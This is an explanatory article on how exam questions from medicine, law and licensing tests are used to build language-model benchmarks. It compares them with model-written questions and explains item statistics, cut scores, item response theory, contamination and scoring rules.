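# Real Exam Questions and Model-Written Questions as Tests of Language Models

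## Examination questions as tests of language models

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large collection of text and can answer questions in ordinary language. Researchers often test these models on medicine, law or finance with questions from the exams people take to enter a profession or a course of study. The main alternative is to have a language model write the questions.

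Spain's health ministry holds exams every year for graduates who want a specialist post in the public health system. In 2013, candidates for the biology posts had to choose which part of the eye contains the pigment that gives it its colour: the pupil, the cornea, the iris (the correct answer), the choroid (a layer of blood vessels behind the retina) or the retina. *HEAD-QA* (Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2019) turned this exam and others from the same ministry into a test for computers. The eye question can be seen on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share data and models.

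In testing, an item is a scored question together with its answer options. The answer on record as correct, here the iris, is the key. The other four options are distractors. A good distractor tempts a candidate who half knows the subject. The choroid and the retina, for example, also contain pigment. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The usual rule is accuracy, the percentage of items on which the model picks the key. *Medmarks* (2026), a recent suite of medical benchmarks, applies this rule to the Spanish exams.

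Accuracy differs from an exam mark even when every question comes from the exam, because the ministry gives human candidates three points for a right answer and takes one away for a wrong one. On a paper with four options per question, blind guessing has an expected score of 3 × 1/4 − 1 × 3/4 = 0 points per question and an expected accuracy of 25%. With five options, as in 2013, it loses a fifth of a point per question on average but still gives 20% accuracy.

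### Licences, specialist posts and school leavers

Licensing exams determine who may practise a profession. Nearly every US jurisdiction requires lawyers to pass the bar exam, which about one in five candidates fails on the first attempt (Bommarito and Katz, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, 2022). South Korea has licence tests for work such as aircraft maintenance and gas engineering. Most of the 35,030 questions in *KMMLU* (2024) come from these tests, some of which are open only to people with at least nine years in the industry.

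Graduate and specialty entrance exams allocate a limited number of places. The Spanish exam is one of these. Its candidates already hold a degree, most prepare for a year or more, and thousands compete for the posts. Their marks determine who can choose, for instance, cardiology at a particular hospital.

Students take a school-leaving exam at the end of secondary education, and it often determines who can enter university. In Turkey, students take the national university entrance exams after four years of high school, and *TurkishMMLU* (2024) describes the multiple-choice questions as covering a range of school subjects.

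The purpose of an exam matters to anyone who borrows its questions. A licensing body needs to know whether a candidate meets a minimum standard, so its exam can be adequate even if it barely separates excellent candidates from good ones. Spain's ministry needs to rank all the candidates. Exam bodies use item statistics, computed from candidates' answers, to help them pick questions that suit the exam's purpose.

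### What a score is evidence of

Picking the iris shows that a model has learned one fact about the eye. A developer who reports 90% on the whole biology exam usually wants to claim more, perhaps that the model has a graduate's command of biology. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure traits such as personality that they could not observe directly.

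A score can be stable and still have poor construct validity. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of an imaginary coding benchmark that ranks models in nearly the same order on every run. Its items come from a popular programming-tutorial site, and the top-ranked models are the ones trained on that site. Running the benchmark again or adding more items from the same site would not improve its validity.

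*LatestEval* (2023) defines contamination as the presence of test examples in a model's training data. Contamination particularly worries people who test models with exam questions, because past papers circulate widely online and developers train models on text from the web.

A model-written question, which many researchers call a synthetic question, is one that a language model writes, typically from a topic or source text that a person provides. This model, called the generator, also writes the key and the distractors unless a person supplies them.

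### How exams became a standard source

When HEAD-QA appeared in 2019, computers were bad at exams. It held 6,765 questions from six healthcare fields. The best program that Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez tried was a search engine: it paired the question with each possible answer, looked up every pair in Wikipedia and chose the pair with the closest match. It got 34.6% right on the English translation, ahead of the neural networks of the day. On the 2016 medicine paper it earned 124 points, where the pass mark was 207 and the ten best candidates averaged 592. (The comparison is rough, since the human exam kept ten questions in reserve.)

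A year later, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presented a much larger test, now called MMLU, with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Students gathered the questions by hand from free websites. Some were practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which many American graduate schools use for admission, and for the US medical licensing exam. Others came from undergraduate courses and from material for readers of Oxford University Press books, so MMLU is only partly an exam benchmark.

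The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, scored 43.9% on MMLU. Random guessing would score 25%, and online workers without special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%. They based this on 95th-percentile scores from the real exams, and made educated guesses where they had no such scores.

In December 2022, Bommarito and Katz gave GPT-3.5 a complete practice set for the multiple-choice part of the bar exam. It answered 50.3% correctly, and they predicted that a model would soon pass that part. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) included a table of 34 results from exams and contests. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, which OpenAI placed at about the 90th percentile of test-takers. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) reports that a reanalysis lowered this ranking considerably.

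GPT-4's other scores in the table were uneven. It reached about the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the GRE but got only 2 out of 5 on Advanced Placement English Literature, an exam for American high-school pupils. OpenAI sourced the exams from public materials and did not train the model specifically for them. Some of the questions were in the training data anyway, so the company also scored each exam without those questions and reported the lower result. On MMLU the model scored 86.4%, close to the estimate of expert performance made less than three years earlier.

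Researchers have disagreed over which exams to use. Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2023) took the 8,062 questions in *AGIEval* from official exams such as the Gaokao (China's college entrance exam), the American law school admission test and China's qualification exam for lawyers. They argued that an exam like the Gaokao, with 12 million candidates a year, sets an officially recognised standard of human ability. But official recognition does not show whether the exam measures the same thing in a model as in a pupil. They also faulted MMLU for not stating its sources, which is a little unfair, as Hendrycks and colleagues name several.

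For *C-EVAL*, Huang, Bai and colleagues avoided the big national exams because everyone has access to them. They collected 13,948 questions in 52 subjects, mainly from mock exams and small local ones, often from PDF or Word files that are harder to harvest than web pages. They also kept the test set's answers private. GPT-4 scored 66.4%, and no other model passed 60%. The precautions seem to have been less effective than they hoped. *MACEval* (2025) cites a study that found contamination rates of 45.8% for C-Eval and 29.1% for MMLU.

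Models have since come close to the ceiling on some exams. In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025), Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 97.6% on mock papers for the first level of the Chartered Financial Analyst qualification. When scores are that high, researchers can no longer use the test to tell the best models apart. Some have responded by making old benchmarks harder. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) removed trivial and faulty MMLU questions and added problems from college exams and other sources. Others have collected more exam papers. *HEAD-QA v2* (Correa-Guillén, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2025) expanded the Spanish collection to 12,751 questions from ten years of exams.

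### How common each source is

The best count of where benchmark questions come from is a November 2025 review by Bean and colleagues. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published from 2018 to 2024. A search of titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then screened out articles that did not test the capabilities of language models, introduced no benchmark, or needed audio or video. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the remaining 522 and kept 445. For each one, they recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, where its items came from, how it was scored and what its makers claimed.

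| Source of items | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| New items that the benchmark's makers wrote by hand | 43.3% |
| Existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Human exams and other pre-existing sources | 38.2% |
| Items that language models generated | 31.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because only a third of the benchmarks relied on a single source. The 38.2% figure for exams also includes "other pre-existing sources", so the share for exams alone is at most 38.2%. In their recommendations, Bean and colleagues describe the same 38.2% as benchmarks that reuse either human exams or earlier benchmarks, which cannot be right if 42.6% reuse earlier benchmarks. The table's wording is more plausible.

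The review also counts every benchmark equally, so a test that every developer runs on every new model weighs the same as one that nobody used again. Its keyword search would have missed MMLU, the most influential exam-style test, because the abstract of the MMLU paper contains neither "benchmark" nor "language model". It also leaves out benchmarks from company laboratories and specialist journals, where medical exams may well be more common. The figures do show that both kinds of question were in wide use by 2024.

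Bean and colleagues advise researchers to prefer new datasets to reused ones. Researchers who reuse a dataset inherit its design, so they have little control over its construct validity, task format or scoring. The questions are also more likely to be in the training data. Their example of an inherited design is the AIME, an American mathematics competition that students take without calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model handles large numbers, which language models struggle with.

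This advice is expert judgement, which the reviewers drew from their notes on the 445 benchmarks and refined over five meetings. They did not run an experiment showing that new questions work better than old ones. The advice also does not favour model-written questions, since people can write new questions too. The reviewers' checklist asks for proof of the quality of every item, "especially for large or automatically generated datasets", and they recommend checking for contamination whenever a language model has written the examples.

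People who use exam questions point to the work that others have already done on them. Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez note that healthcare experts design the Spanish papers. The ministry publishes the answer keys, so Correa-Guillén and colleagues could drop disputed questions by removing those for which it gave no answer. Real candidates have sat the papers, so a model's results can be compared with theirs. Generated questions can cover more of a subject. A Spanish paper has roughly 200 questions and must leave much out, while a generator can write as many as a tester will pay for, on any topic in the syllabus. It can also write them after a model's training has ended. *MACEval* uses new machine-made content for this reason, in place of questions that models may have seen. Generating new questions also avoids having to ask an exam board for copyright permission. Huang and colleagues needed permission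 for about 2,000 of their questions, and the people who collected questions for *MMMU* (2023), a benchmark that combines text and images, were told not to use any source that forbids copying.

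## How examination bodies write and calibrate questions

Doctors must pass the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) to practise in the United States. Before its makers write a question on heart failure, they have to establish that new doctors need to know about it and decide how many questions the topic deserves. Then someone writes the question, other people check it and candidates try it out. Three American organisations, for education researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists, describe good practice in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. They have published it together since 1966, according to *Testing Standards* by the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), one of the three. Exam bodies vary in how much of the *Standards* they follow.

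### From the job to the blueprint

A licensing body begins with a job analysis, a study of what people in the profession do. Experts usually draw up a list of tasks, and a large sample of practitioners rate how often they perform each one and how much it matters. This is quick, but Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, point out that a list of separate tasks can miss the thinking that connects them. They favour studying the problems practitioners have to solve, in the settings where they meet them, and repeating the study every seven to ten years. Some changes require an earlier review, as when the guidelines on hormone replacement therapy changed in the early 2000s and the USMLE's makers reviewed their questions on the subject.

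The job analysis links a licensing exam to the work it licenses people to do. School-leaving exams have no job to analyse, so their writers start from a syllabus, as do the writers of many entrance exams. A good mark on these exams shows command of the syllabus, which may not match any later work.

The next step is the blueprint, a plan that sets how many questions an exam asks on each topic and skill. The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which develops the USMLE, publishes a manual for people who write medical exams, the *NBME Item-Writing Guide* (Billings, DeRuchie and colleagues, 2021). It gives the example of an exam on the heart and circulation, whose blueprint might call for ten questions on ischaemic heart disease, six on high blood pressure, four on systolic heart failure (the heart pumps too weakly) and two on diastolic heart failure (the heart is too stiff to fill properly).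 The blueprint also divides the questions by task, such as diagnosis or prognosis.

With a good blueprint, an examiner can generalise from a couple of hundred answers to a whole subject. A test of general medicine that asked only about the heart would poorly measure a doctor's knowledge of kidneys, however good the questions were. Billings and colleagues recommend at least 100 questions. The blueprint ensures breadth only across the whole exam, so people who borrow part of an exam may lose that breadth. NBME gives away sample questions for each stage, or Step, of the USMLE. Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), who work at NBME, explain in *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment* that these sets follow a shortened blueprint. The Step 1 sample has 120 questions, compared with about 280 in the real exam.

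### Writing the question

Billings and colleagues advise question writers to describe a patient and let the candidate work out what is wrong. They advise against questions like "Which medicine reduces preload (roughly, how full the heart is before it beats) in systolic heart failure?" because a candidate needs only to remember a list of drugs. In a question for first-year medical students, the patient should have textbook signs: he is breathless when he climbs stairs and better when he rests, he wakes at night and has to sit up to breathe, his ankles are swollen, and he has no chest pain. A question for specialists can describe a less typical case. The writer can start from a real patient but should not copy the details too closely, since real patients often have odd features that would mislead candidates.

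A candidate who knows the subject should be able to answer the question with the options covered. The options should all be the same kind of thing, such as diagnoses, so that candidates can rank them on one scale. Distractors can be partly right, as long as experts agree on which option is best.

Colleagues then check the question's facts and key, and look for flaws in the wording. Some flaws make a question harder for reasons unrelated to medicine. If every option runs to three lines, the question partly tests reading speed. Other flaws help candidates who are good at exams but do not know the answer. Writers tend to take the most care over the correct option, so it is often longer than the others. Repeated wording can also give away the answer. In one of the guide's examples, a patient "speaks of experiencing the world as unreal", and the correct term for his symptom is "derealization",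 the only option with "real" in it.

Whether a difficulty is irrelevant depends on who is taking the exam. The AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, uses easy numbers. This is sensible for teenagers, because long multiplication would take time that the organisers want them to spend on mathematical ideas. Bean and colleagues pointed out that the same choice removes a difficulty that matters to researchers testing a language model.

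### Trying it out on candidates

Experts are not very good at predicting which questions candidates will find hard, so exam bodies try questions out before counting them toward scores. *A Checklist Evaluating Credentialing Testing Programs* (Cizek, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) turns the *Standards* into a list of points to check. Trial participants should resemble the eventual candidates as closely as possible and answer under the same conditions.

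Suppose 1,000 people try the heart-failure question and 620 get it right. Its facility, the share of test-takers who answer correctly, is 620/1,000 = 0.62. Many exam bodies call this the p-value, which is unrelated to the p-value in a significance test. Billings and colleagues consider a question of little use for telling candidates apart if its facility is above 0.95 or below 0.30.

Discrimination measures how well a question separates stronger from weaker test-takers. The simplest way to calculate it is to rank everyone by total score and compare the top quarter with the bottom quarter. If 85% of the top group and 35% of the bottom group answered the question correctly, discrimination is 0.85 − 0.35 = 0.50, which is very good. NBME uses the correlation between success on the question and the total score, which runs from −1 to +1. The two methods usually identify the same questions as good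 but give slightly different numbers. For one question in the guide, 90% of the top group and 60% of the bottom group answered correctly, a difference of 0.30, and the correlation was 0.33.

These statistics can expose mistakes that reviewers have missed. On another of the guide's questions, only 2% of candidates chose the official answer, B, while 76% chose C, including 91% of the top quarter. The discrimination was −0.21. Someone had almost certainly recorded the wrong key. On another question, 43% chose B and 31% chose the official answer, D. B was also the most popular answer among the best candidates, so the question probably had two defensible answers. The guide reports a discrimination of −0.09 for this question, which seems inconsistent with its own finding that 40% of the top quarter chose D, compared with 26% of the bottom quarter.

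Small exams often cannot run a proper trial. Margolis and colleagues mention specialist certificates with fewer than 50 candidates a year. If 62% of 50 people answer a question correctly, the 95% margin of error on its facility is about 13 percentage points, compared with 3 points for 1,000 people. The top quarter would contain only 12 or 13 people, so any estimate of the question's discrimination would be very unreliable.

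### Setting the pass mark

A licensing body must also set a cut score, the lowest score that passes. Many bodies use the Angoff method, in which a panel of practitioners starts by imagining a candidate who would only just deserve to pass. The American Board of Radiology's *Standard Setting Produces Fair Results on Initial Certification Exams* describes this candidate as someone who practises safely and handles typical cases well but may struggle with rare ones, and who can tell that something is wrong without always knowing why.

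The judges then estimate what share of these borderline candidates would answer each question correctly. NBCRNA's *Standard Setting Process* describes this for American nurse anaesthetists. Here is an invented example with three judges and three questions.

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Heart failure | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
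| A rare heart-muscle disease | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Expected number right | 2.05 | 1.80 | 1.55 | 1.80 |

The panel expects a borderline candidate to get 1.80 of the three questions right, or 60%. On a 200-question paper with the same averages, the cut score would be 120. Judge A alone would have set it at about 137 and Judge C at about 103. A cut score from this method therefore summarizes expert opinion about human candidates, and a different panel could reach a different figure.

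Some exams set the pass mark without such a panel. Spain's health ministry set the pass mark for its 2016 medicine paper at 35% of the average score of the ten best candidates. Such a mark depends on how well the best candidates score, and reaching it does not show whether a doctor is competent.

Even a well-chosen cut score leaves doubt about candidates close to it. In *Accuracy of a Testing Result* (2026), the US board for respiratory care (NBRC) gives a cut score of 105 correct answers for its asthma educator exam and puts the lower boundary of error at 92. A candidate with 100 fails, but might have passed on another day with other questions. Candidates who fail can usually try again, and Margolis and colleagues note that repeated attempts raise the share of people who pass without being good enough. Under the *Standards*, licensing bodies should report how reliable their scores are and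 how consistent their pass and fail decisions are.

### Live use and faulty questions

Once the heart-failure question has passed all these steps, it goes into a bank from which NBME assembles different versions of the exam. NBME builds every version to the same detailed specifications, but no two are equally hard, so it adjusts the scores statistically, a process known as equating, to make a pass mean the same on each. Yaneva and colleagues say candidates typically need about 60% correct to pass. This figure is approximate because the official scale does not use percentages, and it is less accurate for the free samples, whose difficulty NBME controls less strictly. The Step 3 sample is notably easier than the real exam.

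NBME can also watch a question's statistics over time. If its facility jumps from one year to the next, the question may have leaked. If its discrimination turns negative, the medical advice behind it may have changed. Billings and colleagues recommend that an expert review any question with an apparently wrong key or two possible answers before it is scored. If an exam body finds a fault only after the exam, it can still correct the key or, as Spain's ministry does, annul the question.

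Many researchers assume that a respected exam body has already dealt with faults like these. In *LLMzSzŁ*, Jassem, Ciesiółka and colleagues (2025) presented a benchmark of almost 19,000 questions from Poland's Central Examination Board and argued that the board's credibility minimises the risk of poor questions and wrong answers.

Their own results include a counterexample. A 2018 vocational exam on managing vehicle maintenance had a question about which customers a loyalty programme was for. According to the official key, it was for insolvent customers. The right answer was strategic customers. Jassem and colleagues came across this by looking for questions where a language model gave the official answer a very low probability. They describe only this one error and do not say how many others they looked for, so nobody can work out an error rate from it. Statistics like NBME's would probably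 have revealed the mistake after the exam, since the better candidates would have avoided the official answer. Either the board did not check or it did not correct the published key. (Errors that researchers introduce when they copy exams are a separate problem.)

The Polish results also raise doubts about whether the board keeps its exams equally difficult from year to year. In mechanics, mining and metallurgy, 44% of candidates passed in 2015, 92% in 2018, 59% in 2020 and 100% in 2022. Jassem and colleagues count a candidate as passing with at least 50%. If that mark is not adjusted for difficulty, more candidates pass when the paper is easier. The figures don't prove that difficulty changed, because the candidates may have changed as well and the pass rates cover open questions that are not in the benchmark, but they make it hard to treat the Polish pass mark as a fixed level of skill.

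A good reputation is some evidence of careful work, but Cizek and colleagues warn that a testing programme can do everything on their checklist and still be bad. For example, it might publish reliability figures that are extremely low. Someone choosing exam questions for a benchmark would learn more from the facility and discrimination of each question, and from a list of the questions the board annulled.

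### Why licensing and entrance exams need different questions

Facility depends on who took the trial. The heart-failure question might have a facility of 0.62 among students and 0.95 among cardiologists. Item response theory gets around this by placing people and questions on the same scale. In the two-parameter model, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which controls how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. If ability and difficulty are equal, P is 0.5. With a = 1, a person one unit above the question's difficulty has a 73% chance of getting it right, and a person four units above has a 98% chance.

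An answer is most useful when the examiner could not have predicted it. A strong candidate who gets a very easy question right has told the examiner almost nothing. Statisticians measure this usefulness as information. It is greater when P changes quickly with ability, and smaller when the answer owes a lot to chance. The slope of the curve is aP(1 − P), and the variance of a right-or-wrong answer is P(1 − P). Information is the square of the slope divided by the variance:

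[aP(1 − P)]² / [P(1 − P)] = a²P(1 − P)

With a = 1, a question that matches the candidate's ability yields information of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A question four units too easy yields 0.982 × 0.018, or about 0.018, so about 14 of these easy questions provide as much information as one matched question.

The information in an exam paper is the sum of the information from each question, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of that sum. If 200 questions all match the candidate's ability, the sum is 50 and the standard error is 0.14. If they are all four units too easy, the sum falls to 3.5 and the standard error rises to 0.53, nearly four times as high.

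Two hypothetical exams each have 200 questions, all with a = 1. The licensing exam's questions are all at the pass mark, 0 on the ability scale, while the entrance exam's are all at 4, where the strongest candidates are. The table shows how many questions people of different ability would get right on average.

| Ability | Licensing exam | Entrance exam |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 (just at the pass mark) | 100.0 | 3.6 |
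| 0.5 | 124.5 | 5.9 |
| 4.0 (very strong) | 196.4 | 100.0 |
| 4.5 | 197.8 | 124.5 |

On the licensing exam, two candidates half a unit apart in ability differ by 24 or 25 questions near the pass mark, but by only between one and two questions if both are very strong. The entrance exam has the reverse pattern. Real papers contain a mixture of difficulties, and weak candidates also gain marks by guessing, which a three-parameter version of the model takes into account. But an exam body with a limited number of questions still has to choose which levels of ability to measure most precisely.

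A licensing body needs precision at the pass mark because, as Margolis and colleagues explain, a false pass may license a dangerous practitioner and a false fail keeps out a competent one. According to Yaneva and colleagues, first-time USMLE candidates from accredited medical schools score about two standard deviations above the passing standard on average, so most of them are well above the point where precision matters. Spain's ministry has to rank its candidates, so it also needs precision higher up the scale.

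The same choice matters when the questions are used to compare language models. A licensing exam can help to show whether a model has reached a basic standard, but it is poorly suited to deciding which of two excellent models is better. An entrance exam should do this better if questions that are hard for people are also hard for models, which is far from certain.

### Whether good scores predict good practice

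None of these steps shows that people who do well in an exam do their jobs well. Mehrens, in *Assessing the Quality of Teacher Assessment Tests*, argues that licensing bodies need not start by showing this. A licence is meant to keep out people who lack the minimum competence to avoid harming clients, so in his view the most appropriate evidence is that the questions cover that minimum. At least one American court seems to have been satisfied with such evidence. Margolis and colleagues describe a lawsuit over an exam for teachers in which the court accepted the exam on the evidence of a job analysis, even though the court's own expert thought it had not been properly validated.

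Researchers in medicine have gone further and compared doctors' exam scores with their later work. In Quebec, scores on licensing and specialty certification exams were related to the quality of doctors' preventive care and disease management over the next four to seven years. Among American specialists in internal medicine, those who scored in the top quarter on their certification exam had 17% higher odds of giving diabetes patients the care that guidelines recommend than those in the bottom quarter. This difference is modest. If half of the bottom group's patients received such care, about 54% of the top group's would. Doctors who score higher on certification exams also face fewer disciplinary actions by state medical boards.

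Margolis and colleagues find the evidence convincing as a whole but acknowledge its limits. People who fail a licensing exam never practise, so nobody can find out how they would have done. Most of the studies are correlational, and doctors with high scores may also work in better hospitals or have healthier patients. Researchers can only partly adjust for these differences. The studies closest to an experiment compared similar doctors before and after a change in the rules on keeping up certification. They tested the effect of the requirement, not whether higher scores lead to better care. Margolis works for NBME and Lipner for the American Board of Internal Medicine, both of which run exams.

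Outside medicine, there is less evidence linking licensing exam results to good practice. Caldwell (2015), in *Licensing exams get a failing grade*, complained that no study of psychotherapists had linked exam results to safe or effective practice. He added that research in teaching and nursing had found no sign that licensing exams made the workforce safer or more effective, and that the exams disproportionately kept out Hispanic candidates and people who did not speak English at home. He does not name the studies, so this is weaker evidence than the medical research, but it suggests that the results from medicine may not apply to other fields.

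Caldwell's figures for California show that an exam may screen out few candidates. In the first half of 2013, 86% of first-time candidates passed the clinical exam for family therapists, as did 74% of those on their second attempt and just over half of those on their third or later. If a single group kept trying and passed at these rates, about 98% would pass within three attempts. Caldwell accepts that this could be good news, because people prepare seriously for the exam and may arrive with the knowledge they need. Finding out whether the exam also keeps unsafe therapists away from patients would require following therapists into practice, which nobody had done when he wrote.

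## Turning a past exam paper into a benchmark

An exam body checks its questions for use in a whole paper that people sit under exam conditions. To test a language model with that paper, researchers must first convert it into a file of separate questions, each with its options and correct answer. The conversion can add faults and remove some of the features that made the exam worth using.

*KMMLU*, a Korean benchmark from 2024, draws mainly on South Korea's licence tests. *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines its faults and offers two replacements. KMMLU-Redux is a cleaned selection from the original, and KMMLU-Pro is a new collection of 2,822 questions from the exams for 14 professions, including law, accountancy and pharmacy. Guijin Son, the original paper's first author, also worked on the 2025 paper.

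### Copying the questions

The *KMMLU* team used a program to collect 371,002 questions from websites where people post exam papers. This takes little work, but whoever posted a paper may have mistyped a formula, left out a diagram or run the answer into the question. Filters then removed obvious copying errors, repeats and questions with fewer than four options, which left 243,777. Much of what they removed was repeats, because many of the exams reuse questions in later seasons.

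Hong and colleagues built most of KMMLU-Pro from exam papers they downloaded as PDFs from government websites. For the lawyers', physicians', dentists' and pharmacists' exams, they reused two earlier Korean datasets, which supplied 823 questions, or 29% of the total. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to convert the PDFs into text. It had trouble with tables and blurred scans, so 23 people checked its output. The check took eight working days and cost about $14,000. The checkers were graduates but did not need to know the professions, because the answer keys came from the official papers. They could spot a misread digit but would probably have missed an error in the official keys.

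Pictures are harder to deal with, since many benchmarks are for models that read only text. The Korean reviewers described a picture where they could and otherwise dropped the question. Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models True Healthcare Jacks-of-All-Trades?*, built a benchmark called EMPEC from Taiwan's exams for 20 health professions and left out every question that needed an image or a table. Both methods change the exam. Dentists have to read X-rays, so an exam without them tests less of their work. A description can also give away part of the answer, because someone who writes "there is a dark area around the root of the tooth" has already found what the candidate was supposed to find.

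Exams often ask several questions about one patient and describe the patient only once. A program that splits the paper into separate questions leaves most of them without the description. Luo and colleagues copied the description into each question.

### Repeats and faulty questions

Hong and colleagues compared the text of the 35,030 test questions left in KMMLU after filtering and found that 5.36% were duplicates. A question that appears twice counts twice in the score. They also found a 5.46% overlap between the test questions and the training questions KMMLU provides, so a developer who trained a model on the training questions would have taught it some of the answers.

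They then searched the test questions for four kinds of fault. They used GPT-4o to look for three of them and a simple text search to find the fourth, questions that contained their own answer.

| Fault | Questions | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear wording or bad grammar | 1,284 | 3.7% |
| Wrong mathematical or chemical notation | 846 | 2.4% |
| Missing information, such as a table | 512 | 1.5% |
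| Answer given away in the question | 42 | 0.1% |
| Total | 2,684 | 7.7% |

The paper's total of 7.66% is easy to misread because it counts slight faults alongside serious ones. The instructions to GPT-4o gave "m2" in place of "m²" as an example of wrong notation and stray spaces inside words as an example of bad grammar, and a strong model can probably cope with either. But nobody could answer a question about a missing table except by luck. The search also did not cover wrong answer keys, which are the most damaging fault because they mark a model's correct answers as wrong.

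KMMLU's test set may have a higher proportion of wrong answer keys than the exams it came from. KMMLU had real candidates' results for about 90% of the exams, and it drew its test set from the questions that the fewest candidates answered correctly. A question can have few correct answers because it is hard or because its key is wrong. Suppose that 1% of the 243,777 questions had a wrong key, and that the candidates' results were calculated with the same key. If all 2,438 of those questions ended up in the test set, they would make up 7% of it. That is the worst case at a 1% error rate, and nobody has measured the true figure.

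The *KMMLU* team tried to catch errors by putting the questions online for six months. They received five reports and changed 741 questions as a result. They also went through the whole test set by hand to remove copyrighted material and reported no further errors, but they were looking for copyright problems and evidently did not notice missing tables.

Models did better on questions that gave away the answer than on clean ones, and worse on questions with the other three faults. But these effects barely changed how the models ranked. Across a range of models, the rank correlation between scores on KMMLU and on the cleaned KMMLU-Redux was 0.995, where 1 would mean an identical order. The faulty version was therefore good enough for finding out which of two models was better, but not whether a model could reach 90%, because faulty questions limit how high a model can score.

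### Choosing which questions to keep

Researchers usually divide their questions into a training set, a small development set for examples and a test set. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) randomly split the questions in MedQA, a widely used medical benchmark, into 80% for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing. *MedMCQA* (2022), which covers entrance exams for Indian doctors, kept all the questions from each exam in the same set. This is safer when questions from the same exam resemble one another, because a model cannot then train on one question and be tested on a similar one.

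A random sample of an exam's questions keeps roughly the same mix of topics and difficulty, but many teams do not sample randomly. KMMLU kept the questions with the lowest human accuracy. To make KMMLU-Redux, Hong and colleagues took the latest paper for each of 100 technical qualifications, tested seven small models on the questions, and removed those that at least four models got right. This removed 38.6% of the questions, and further cleaning left 2,587.

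Choosing hard questions helps to separate strong models, but the exam's pass mark no longer applies. Suppose a candidate gets 70 of a paper's 100 questions right. If researchers delete 39 easy questions, all of which the candidate answered correctly, the score falls from 70% to 31 out of 61, or 51%, although the candidate's ability hasn't changed. The KMMLU paper overlooks this when it treats 80% as the minimum expected of a human expert, because most of its licence exams require 80% to pass. Experts who just reach 80% on the full exams would probably score lower on the questions that people find hardest.

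KMMLU-Pro avoids the problem by keeping all the usable questions from the latest sitting. Hong and colleagues plan to replace the questions every year, partly so that models cannot memorise them.

### Scoring by the rules of the exam

To score a multiple-choice test, a program has to find the model's choice in the text the model produced. Hong and colleagues asked for a fixed phrase followed by a letter. Meta's Llama 4 Scout tended to end its answers with "The best answer is" instead, even when the instructions were in Korean. It scored 58% on KMMLU-Pro with English instructions and 29% with Korean ones. Most of that difference probably has nothing to do with the model's knowledge of Korean law or medicine. For each model they tested with instructions in both languages, Hong and colleagues reported the better result.

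Questions with several right answers cause similar trouble. *CPsyExam* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tests models on Chinese psychology exams that include such questions. On the multiple-answer questions about psychological knowledge, GPT-4 scored 11% at first and 44% when it was given five examples. It is unlikely to have learned much psychology from five examples, so the first score must partly reflect difficulty with the answer format.

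Accuracy counts every question equally, but most licensing bodies do not. In Korea, candidates usually need at least 40% in every subject and an average of at least 60%. On an exam with four equally weighted subjects, a candidate who scores 95%, 90%, 90% and 35% averages 77.5% but fails, while one who scores 60% in every subject passes. A licensing body has good reason to prefer the second candidate, because a pharmacist who knows a lot of chemistry but almost no drug law could do harm.

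Hong and colleagues applied these rules to KMMLU-Pro. The table shows some of the results they published in July 2025. The models include o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can do the same in its "thinking" mode.

| Model | Accuracy | Licences passed, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 78.09% | 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 77.70% | 12 |
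| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking | 74.52% | 10 |
| o3 | 73.60% | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.99% | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.33% | 7 |

The most accurate model, o1, passed two fewer exams than Claude with thinking. Hong and colleagues conclude that licences reward balanced knowledge. The rule for passing does reward it, but the comparison between these two models is weak evidence, because their accuracy differs by 11 questions out of 2,822 and each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. The number of passes is also uncertain, since one more right answer can turn a fail into a pass. The pharmacists' exam illustrates the rule better. OpenAI's o3-mini answered 89% of it correctly but failed because it scored below 40% in the subject that covers law. No model passed the accountants' exam, although o3 got 74% of its questions right.

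Luo and colleagues made the opposite choice in Taiwan. They wanted to measure knowledge of healthcare, so they removed subjects such as pharmaceutical regulation, where the rules apply only locally. Pharmacists in Taiwan still have to know those rules. If Hong and colleagues had removed the same kind of subject, o3-mini would probably have passed.

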